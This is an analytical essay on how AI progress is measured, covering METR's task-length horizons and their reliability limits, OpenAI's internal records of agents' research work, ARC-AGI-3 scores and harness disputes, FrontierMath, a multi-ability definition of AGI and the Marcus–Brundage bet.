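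Long tasks are hard partly because mistakes accumulate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. In the simplest version of this idea, a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

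p = 2^(−t/h)

The table applies this formula to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and compares it with METR's curve, using the β of 0.6 from the earlier example.

| Success rate required | Longest task, constant risk of failure | Longest task, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 95% | 53 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |

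An employer who needs 99% success can therefore give a model with a 12-hour horizon only minutes of work. If horizons at every success rate grow together, the 99% horizon will reach 12 hours after six to eight more doublings. That would take roughly two to four years at METR's fastest and slowest recent rates for whole series. However, nobody has tested either curve at 99%, and a few faulty tasks would spoil such a test.

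How much reliability matters depends on how the work is checked. A reader of Marcus's essay notes that a 50% success rate is transformative for a programmer who reviews the output and keeps only the good results, but disastrous for a company that sends it straight to customers. Where a quick automatic check exists, the model can also try again after a failure. If attempts fail independently, a model with a 50% chance of success on each has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four.

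Failures are only partly random. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third and always failed at another third. If it has an even chance on the rest, four attempts at each task raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 65%. Extra attempts don't help when nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

### What METR's tasks leave out

METR's original paper lists five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin builds much of his case on them. In METR's tasks, software scores every answer, the model doesn't have to work or compete with anyone else, it rarely has to manage limited resources, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, and nothing changes unless the model changes it. Someone repairing a live payment system has none of these advantages. A colleague may edit the same code, and one careless command could delete customers' records. Lee adds that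 people often disagree about whether a finished piece of real work is good.

METR's researchers divided these differences into 16 factors and gave a messiness score to every task that takes people at least a minute. No model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result because those tasks are closest to a programmer's real work. However, the 30% figure covers only models from early 2025 or before, and it doesn't separate the effect of messiness from that of task length. Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates had been rising about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half, and that trend matters more for a forecast than the level of success does.

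Witkin's other main objection is to the human completion times. METR compared its hired testers with its engineers on problems from METR's own code, and the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. The testers had never seen the code, so a model with a five-hour horizon might save an experienced employee an hour or less. The testers also earned an hourly rate, so most had little financial reason to hurry, although METR paid bonuses for speed.

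METR's doubling time would not change if the recorded times were off by the same proportion for every task, but Witkin argues that the error is probably proportionally larger for long tasks. Anyone can finish a short task in a minute or two, while an expert might finish a "long" one in a fraction of the recorded time, which would make the true curve shallower than METR's.

His objection could greatly lower the estimated growth rate. Horizons grew from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, which is about 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. If METR's times are right for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, horizons doubled only 4.4 times, or once every eight months.

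But some of Witkin's own evidence suggests that progress was faster than METR estimated. METR watched recordings of its testers and found that they spent 25 to 75% of their time on short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which inflates the recorded times for those tasks. If GPT-4's true horizon was half the recorded one and the times for long tasks are right, horizons doubled every four months. Witkin shows that METR's slope is uncertain, but not that it is too steep. He also goes too far when he concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph. One commenter on his essay notes that METR later looked beyond software and found the exponential trend in other fields too.

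### OpenAI's records of its own research

Both sides have lacked measurements of how AI performs on real work. The best so far come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a November follow-up with the same main title. They cover the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents as part of their jobs.

| Human time for the assignment | Success without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
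|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI explained in September that it calculated its success rates by having an AI agent judge whether each assignment had succeeded. It sorted assignments by an estimate of how long a person would need, but nobody timed people on the same work. OpenAI also left out assignments whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable, but it probably removes many of the messiest assignments, so even these records may overstate the agents' success.

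OpenAI changed its method between the September and November reports, so it is unwise to combine their figures into one series. Both columns in the table come from the November report. The September report also counted successes with human help, and over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour assignments had needed at least one intervention.

AI agents' success rates vary greatly with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and worst at writing the software that runs finished models (25%). They succeeded 29% of the time at building training environments for models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026),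 a Russian news report.

Such large differences mean that the overall success rate can rise without any improvement in the models. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring assignments and 30% of everything else. If monitoring grows from a fifth to two-fifths of assignments, overall success rises from about 40% to about 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. Such changes could also make the improvement look smaller than it is, because people tend to give a better tool harder work. OpenAI's September report described a shift towards longer and higher-level assignments.

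Even a 46% success rate can save time if failures can be found quickly enough. A researcher might give an agent a three-hour assignment, check the result, and do the work personally if the agent has failed. If the check takes 20 minutes, the researcher spends just under two hours on average at October's 46% success rate, compared with two hours 39 minutes at March's 23%. If the check takes an hour, the average is about two hours 37 minutes at October's rate but over three hours at March's, which is longer than doing the assignment without the agent. Long checks are realistic, since TechRadar reports that apparently finished work often contains mistakes that take substantial correction.

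OpenAI's staff clearly value their agents. The Russian report describes a survey that asked 101 of them what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people can match the full team without agents, each person is about 1.7 times as productive with agents. That is far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's informal polls, though the survey question was hypothetical and people judge their own productivity badly.

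### Sixteen minutes and nine minutes

Naam makes the most direct comparison between these records and the benchmarks in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on assignments of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. He also used the models' ECI scores to predict their 80% horizons on METR's scale. The predictions were 33 times as long as his OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as his Google one, or roughly nine and six hours. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

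A rough check supports the 16-minute figure. It fits METR's formula to the October success rates of 46% and 35%, using the geometric mean of each length band (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length. This gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the success rates because it is far below the task lengths used in the fit. If success on the longer band were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

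Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and for errors in the tools that agents use. This is fair, because METR chose tasks it believed people could complete, whereas a researcher may ask for something impossible. He describes no similar adjustment to the Google figure, so the factors of 33 and 41 may not be quite comparable. In the rough check, assuming that nobody could have completed 20% of the assignments raises the 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes, which matters but is far too small a change to close a 33-fold gap.

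The choice of people to compare AI with could account for much more of the gap. METR's times come mostly from people new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for people who already know the code, the same work counts as a much shorter task at OpenAI than at METR. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its testers, and dividing the 33-fold gap by those numbers leaves a gap of about 2 to 7. Naam knows about this problem and estimates that experts are up to ten times faster than METR's testers, which would leave a gap of about three. In that case, most of the gap he found comes from comparing AI with different groups of people, and only the rest shows AI doing worse at real work.

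The gap still matters to an employer, who wants to know how much of an experienced employee's time a model can save. Anyone who takes a nine-hour horizon to mean that a model can do nine hours of such an employee's work will be badly disappointed.

### A constant gap or a widening one

If the gap is constant, forecasters of rapid progress can reasonably reply that it would only delay gains in real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and Naam notes that even a factor of 100 is fewer than seven. Real work would trail the benchmarks by about 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or by about 32 months at the long-run doubling time of 196 days. A forecast for 2027 would move to between 2028 and 2030, which would hardly matter over twenty years.

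A widening gap between benchmarks and real work is a much bigger problem than a constant one. Suppose horizons double every four months on benchmarks but every eight months in real work. After five years, an 80% horizon that started at 16 minutes in real work would reach about 48 hours, a little more than a working week. If the gap had stayed constant, the horizon would have reached more than four working years. Growth in real work would still be exponential, but forecasts based on the benchmarks would be further off every year.

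Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, so the next table uses the published rates for March and October, which are seven months apart. It shows the results of fitting METR's formula to both rates under three assumptions about how many assignments were impossible.

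| Assignments nobody could complete | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Growth at 80% | Growth at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 1.7-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 2.3-fold | 3.4-fold |

For comparison, TechRadar reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the ECI, or about 9.6 points in seven months. As a rule of thumb, the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point gain, so it should have grown 3.8-fold in that time.

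Growth at 80% falls short of that in every row, so Naam is probably right that the gap widened, but he can't say with any confidence how fast. Impossible assignments hold down the success rate however good the model is, and this affects the 80% horizon most. If a quarter of assignments were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 80%. The more impossible assignments there are, the more of the apparent slowness is due to them rather than to the agents. At 50% success, growth in real work came much closer to the benchmark's pace. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show how the gap changed.

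The forecasters' simpler claim, that AI is also getting better at real work, doesn't depend on a fitted curve. In March OpenAI's agents completed 23% of 2-to-4-hour assignments, and in October they completed 35% of 4-to-8-hour assignments. At these modest success rates, the length of work they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Unless researchers had switched to much easier assignments, that is about as fast as the original METR trend.

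### Work that calls for judgement

Longer horizons would not help much if models lack an ability that some work requires throughout. The ability usually suggested is judgement, because nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a wise choice. For this reason, Epoch AI warned that the speed-up it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

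In November, Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that can't be scored mechanically to METR's tests. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation task resembles the work that matters for a feedback loop, since AI researchers constantly have to decide what to measure. But a score of zero is weak evidence about progress, because the designs may have gone from hopeless to nearly useful without METR's staff finding one they would use. An all-or-nothing arithmetic test hides improvement in the same way. The result would be more informative if METR also published how many designs by outside researchers its staff found useful, and repeated the test with later models. The philosophy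 task includes a human comparison but is further from AI research. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short, but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

OpenAI's agents also struggle to plan experiments, TechRadar reports, and some of the company's researchers complain that the agents lack research taste. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) summarises OpenAI researchers' accounts of where the main ideas behind the company's recent models came from. The researchers responsible for the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some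 ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had found key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

A few people's recollections suggest that Codex has begun to do more in the research than carry out instructions. They don't show that it can choose a research direction by itself, and it is hard to say who had an idea first in a long conversation. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

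## Tests of general capability that would show a step change

METR and OpenAI designed their records to measure how much work AI can do, not to detect a leap. Other tests try to measure general ability more directly. Scores on one rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within six months in 2026, and its organisers spoke of a step change. Whether they were right depends on how the test works and on what happened to it during those six months.

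### What a convincing test needs

Testers should fix the tasks in advance and keep them private, because anyone who knows the tasks can prepare for them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a trial with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known puzzle game using a hand-built harness, but zero on an unfamiliar game.

It is hard to keep test tasks completely private because companies run their best models on their own computers. Testers have to send them the tasks, and a company could keep a copy. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the best-known series of such tests, calls tasks shared this way *semi-private*. It keeps a separate set for a competition in which every entry runs offline. That set is much safer, but the leading commercial models can't be entered.

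A test also needs results from people, with details of who they were and what they had to work with, since METR's engineers were far faster than its hired testers. Human results also help to expose faulty questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. Errors like these can make AI look worse than it is, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong.

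The test must leave room above current scores, since a model can't gain more than ten points on a test where its predecessor got 90%. It must also be easy enough for earlier models to have scored above zero. If they all scored zero, the test can't show how fast they were improving, so it can't show whether progress has sped up.

The harness and the budget should stay the same over time. On the first ARC test, OpenAI's o3 used about $4,500 of computation per task. A year later GPT-5.2 used about $12, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel, so the two models' scores reflect very different budgets. Test conditions also change in smaller ways. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, posted around the start of June 2026, announced new instructions for the models and a spending cap for each game. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored, because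 that would have cost about $40,000.

The hardest condition to enforce is that developers not train a model for the test's format. Even if the tasks are secret, the format is usually public, and a company can generate thousands of similar puzzles and reward its model for solving them. The model may well learn something useful from this practice, but its score becomes weaker evidence of general ability. Because companies rarely publish their training data, the best available check is a second private test that requires the same ability in a different form.

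### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thinks most AI tests measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, after allowing for what a system already knew and how much practice it had. Suppose two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, provided both started with the same knowledge.

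The definition is hard to apply in full because nobody knows how to compare a language model's training on trillions of words with a person's childhood, or how much useful knowledge evolution gives people at birth. Chollet's tests reduce the problem by requiring only very basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and can be counted.

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, a test from 2019, shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation.

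ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules interact. The winner of that year's offline competition scored 24%, according to ARC Prize. Much of the progress that year came from what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls refinement loops, in which a system writes a program for one task and improves it step by step using feedback on how well it works. By December the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public tasks with such a loop built around GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Neither grid test now leaves much room for improvement. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models at 98.5% on the first and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on the second.

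ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the grids with 135 turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover both the goal and the rules. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game labelled cd82, in which one button rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to reproduce a small picture shown in the top left corner by lining up the bucket before dipping it. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified what the first button did by its fourth step and what the other did by its sixth, but it never combined the two facts. In a different game, GPT-5.5 guessed that it might be playing the arcade game Breakout, when the task was about combinations of keys.

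The scoring follows Chollet's definition by comparing the number of moves an AI needs with the number a person needs:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and a model needs 20, the model scores 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. At launch, the human baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. By September, ARC Prize described the baseline as the median among players who completed the level, which is an easier standard to match.

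Squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions makes steady improvement look sudden, as all-or-nothing marking does in arithmetic. A model that needs four times as many actions as a person scores 6%. Halving the number of actions raises the score to 25%, and halving it again raises it to 100%.

### From half a percent to the ceiling

The table gives the main ARC-AGI-3 results for 2026. The Standard harness discards a model's reasoning after each move but lets the model keep notes. The other column covers harnesses that keep the reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls its own harness of this kind the Provider Adapter.

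| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | around 1 June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
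| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The first figure is a later revision by ARC Prize, since the best score at launch was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 0.37%. The July record is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The latest scores on the Standard harness are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December. ARC Prize's list doesn't include the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it can't be the Standard one, because the model scored 81.2% on that.

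OpenAI was the first to complain about the harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol could settle a long-standing mathematical conjecture yet do so badly at simple games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and its history condensed. That is nearly five times its earlier score of 7.8%, but OpenAI's title claims only a tripling, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games.

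Chollet's reply was reasonable. He objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

The choice of harness can affect a model's score more than its reasoning effort does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, mixes the two harnesses, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. Scores on the Standard harness also do not always rise with reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra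 scored 35.2% with reasoning off, twice its score at low effort.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago and it is strange to deny a model the same memory. The Standard harness has the longer record for comparing models with each other, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under that harness.

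Astra did better than people on ARC Prize's measure of learning efficiency. The organisers had tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected efficiency to keep separating humans from AI even after models began to finish the games.

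Comparing costs gives a very different result. The semi-private set had 55 games when ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8. If it was the same size in September, Astra cost about $475 a game on the Standard harness and $340 a game for its best score in the adapter. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. So Astra learned from fewer moves but cost roughly 25 to 40 times as much. Neither figure includes the experience Astra gained in training, which should count under Chollet's definition.

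### Which leap, if any, this was

Astra's Standard score is not clearly a jump. An S-curve fitted through the 0.5% score from late March and Opus 5's score in July predicts 66% for 3 September, slightly more than Astra achieved. A straight line predicts 40%, which would put Astra about three months ahead of the trend, but an S-curve makes more sense for a score that can't exceed 100%. The S-curve also predicts 96% by 9 November, when Fable 5.2 came out, so progress on the Standard harness has been slower than the curve since the summer.

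Opus 5 is a better candidate for a jump, since it nearly quadrupled GPT-5.6 Sol's record. But in OpenAI's test, Sol scores higher than Opus 5 when Sol keeps its reasoning, so much of Opus 5's lead may be due to the harness.

ARC-AGI-3 can't show an acceleration, because detecting one requires a measured rate of progress from before the change, and for most models released before June the test shows only that they scored less than 1%. Within a few months, the best models were close to the maximum score in the adapter. In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* extrapolated from the scores and expected saturation by the end of the year. This was right for the adapter and too early for the Standard harness, but extrapolating from so few points is a weak test of any theory.

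The case for a new kind of ability is stronger. Several models from three companies scored almost nothing, even though the test gives credit for individual levels, and then scores rose sharply. ARC Prize also saw the models' behaviour change. Earlier models noticed what single buttons did but didn't work out how the game fitted together. Astra invented a compact notation for objects, positions and plans to keep track of the game. ARC Prize says that once the leading models understand a game's mechanics, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. That suggests scores rose mainly because models began to understand the games, with squaring explaining only part of the rise.

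The first of two serious doubts is that the earlier models may have had more ability than their scores showed. If losing its reasoning after every move held back GPT-5.6 Sol so badly, it may have held back GPT-5.5 too. Running the older models with their reasoning kept would test this. Scores of 10 or 20% would point to gradual improvement, while scores that stayed near zero would make a new ability much more plausible. The test would cost very little compared with what companies spend on training.

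The second doubt is whether Opus 5 was trained for the format. It was the first Anthropic model developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it roughly tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but he can't tell from his test what Anthropic trained on.

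The offline competition shows how far specialisation can go. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That beats the previous year's winning score, though on a different set of tasks. Nobody would call so small a model generally intelligent, so a high ARC score is not enough to establish general ability. A low score can still be informative. Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small all score between 61% and 82% on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles but less than 6% on ARC-AGI-3's games, so doing well on the puzzles doesn't guarantee doing well in the games.

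ARC Prize concludes that Astra is a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but does not claim that it is AGI. The organisers have not changed their standard, since they said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. They note that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. Chollet called o3 a "step-function increase" in December 2024, which suggests that the organisers use the term for advances that can happen every couple of years.

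*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI went further and thought Astra probably marked the arrival of AGI, and that its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words of the title. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A score on a puzzle game can't show that a system meets this definition, and in October OpenAI's own agents still failed at most of the longer research assignments they were given.

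ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. This would address the sceptics' main complaint, but the new test may lose the best feature of the earlier ones, which was that ordinary people could do them. An AI that failed those tests therefore lacked something most people have. If ordinary people can't do the new tasks, a low score will be much harder to interpret.

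### Ten abilities instead of one

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, scores ten separate abilities instead of starting from a single principle as Chollet does. It defines AGI as AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities are drawn from research on human intelligence and are worth ten points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%.

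The separate scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but, like GPT-4, scored zero for storing long-term memories. That zero reflects the inability to learn on the job that Patel complained about. If a later model scored six or seven for storing long-term memories, that would be good evidence of a new kind of ability.

The total score could hide this, because a model that perfected the other nine abilities and still stored nothing would score 90%. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, and nothing shows that a point for speed is worth as much as a point for reasoning. The battery does not test physical skill or whether a system can use its abilities together over months of work.

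Hendrycks and colleagues warn that using a strength to cover up a weakness can inflate the scores. For example, a company could give a model an enormous context window and present it as memory. To check, an examiner could teach the model something, remove the conversation, and ask about it a week later, after the model has done a great deal of other work. Their framework is more a specification than a fixed set of questions, so two examiners could follow it and use material of different difficulty. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to detect a jump of a few points.

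### Mathematics that no one can look up

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best score on its 50 research-level problems was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a score of 98% for *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI's own figure was 97.6%. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after launch, once Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had managed.

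This is strong evidence of progress on hard, well-defined problems. The size of the gain is less certain, because the later score is for a corrected set of 43 problems and the earlier one is for the original 50. OpenAI had also paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, although Epoch AI held some back. Tier 4 problems require answers that a computer can check, so they don't test whether a model would have thought of a question worth asking.

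FrontierMath Erdős deals with some of these weaknesses by giving models fixed budgets and unsolved problems from the hundreds left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Models can't have memorised the solutions, because none are known, and companies can't raise their scores merely by spending more on the test. If each new model solved many more problems than the last for the same money, that would be good evidence of acceleration in mathematics.

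However, the problems vary greatly in difficulty. Excellent mathematicians have tried and failed to solve some of them, while others are open mainly because few people have tried. Models will probably solve the neglected ones first, so a burst of early solutions followed by a long pause wouldn't mean that AI had stopped improving. There is also no simple human baseline, because no one knows what mathematicians would achieve if they were paid to work through the whole list.

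Old solutions can be mistaken for new ones. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had only found published papers that contained the solutions. Because the problems are public, a company could also spend millions of dollars solving some of them privately, train its next model on the results, and then have that model reproduce them within the budget as if they were new. Judges would need to know what was in the training data, or use problems that mathematicians posed after training ended.

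### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Of the tests here, this one most directly targets what sceptics say is missing. General relativity was a new theory of gravity, and checking proofs could not have produced it unless somebody first had the idea that mass curves space and time.

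A pass would be easy to interpret because general relativity makes precise predictions. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun should bend passing starlight by about 0.83 seconds of arc. The finished theory roughly doubled this figure. It also explained why Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allows, a discrepancy astronomers had known about for decades. A model that derived both the larger deflection and Mercury's extra shift from one theory, and could explain how, would have shown more than an ability to write vaguely about curved space.

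A failure would be much harder to interpret. The surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what today's models train on, so the model might fail because it was weak in general. Researchers could check by first asking it to solve ordinary physics problems of the period. They could also repeat the test with other dates and discoveries, since success with a single theory might be luck.

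Cheating would be easy, even by accident. A scanned book from 1905 might have a preface from 1950 that gives away the answer. The instructions could also reveal too much. "Find a theory of gravity that is consistent with special relativity" would give the model the question that Einstein spent years on. And if the model wrote 10,000 theories, a physicist who knew the right answer could pick it out, but nobody in 1911 could have done so. In a fair test, the model would choose its own problem, select its best theory and specify which observation would test it.

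### Predictions that can fail

Sceptics have sometimes said in advance what would change their minds. At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The table compares each task with the nearest evidence so far. Judges will decide the result, and the right-hand column is only a rough guide to how they might rule.

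| Task in the bet | State of the evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | close, given the very long proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, though judges should sample ordinary papers |
| Master almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it | partly there, since models handle ARC-AGI-3's games, which are small and turn-based |
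| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert | size no longer a problem, freedom from bugs still in doubt |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little human help | arguable, because the best candidates are in mathematics and one was joint work with a mathematician |
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | open |
| Do the same for a new novel | open |
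| Write short biographies without inventing anything | open, and a few good examples would not settle it |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | open, for the same reason |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book with little human help | no widely accepted example |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay with little human help | no widely accepted example |

The evidence on code comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. An Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. After eight days of directing more than 1,000 copies of itself, the model had one that starts up on a laptop. That is impressive, but it's the company's own account, and a prototype can start up and still have many bugs.

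Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two tasks. If the judges reject the book and the screenplay, AI has to succeed at everything else, including the discovery and the tasks that forbid invented facts. Marcus could therefore win even if AI transforms mathematics and programming. This makes the bet a poor test of whether AI is speeding up, though it is a good test of breadth and reliability.

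In May 2026 Marcus added some shorter-term predictions about Claude Mythos. He expected it to score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures whether AI can complete real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark appeared in October 2025, so even a sevenfold improvement would have stayed below 20%. He also expected no meaningful improvement at physical jobs. In November Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Fable 5.2 for some of the physical tasks the model can now do. This is a large gain from one model to the next, and possibly a jump, but a result in simulation doesn't show that the model can do physical jobs.

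These predictions are more useful than most of the argument about AI because they can be proven wrong. People who believe a leap has occurred have been less willing to name a result that would change their minds. The last table gives a possible result of this kind for each side.

| Test | Leap it could detect | Latest result | Result that should move sceptics | Result that should move believers in a leap |
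|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | jump, and to some extent a new kind of ability | 81.2% on the Standard harness, 100% with the adapter | older models stay near zero even when they keep their reasoning | older models do fairly well once they keep it |
| ARC-AGI-4 | jump or new kind of ability | launch planned for early 2027 | a model trained before the format became public matches people | scores stay near zero for two years while other benchmarks climb |
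| *A Definition of AGI* | new kind of ability | 57% for GPT-5, with zero for storing memories | lasting memory without help from a long context window | the total keeps rising and memory stays at zero |
| FrontierMath | jump or acceleration, in mathematics only | Tier 4 saturated at 97.6% | each new model solves many more Erdős problems on the same budget | solutions dry up once the neglected problems are gone |
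| 1911 test | new kind of ability | no known pass | correct figures for starlight and Mercury, without hints | a model that is good at the physics of 1911 finds nothing beyond it |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | new kinds of ability, across many fields | undecided until the end of 2027 | eight or more tasks done | fewer than eight, with invented facts among the reasons |
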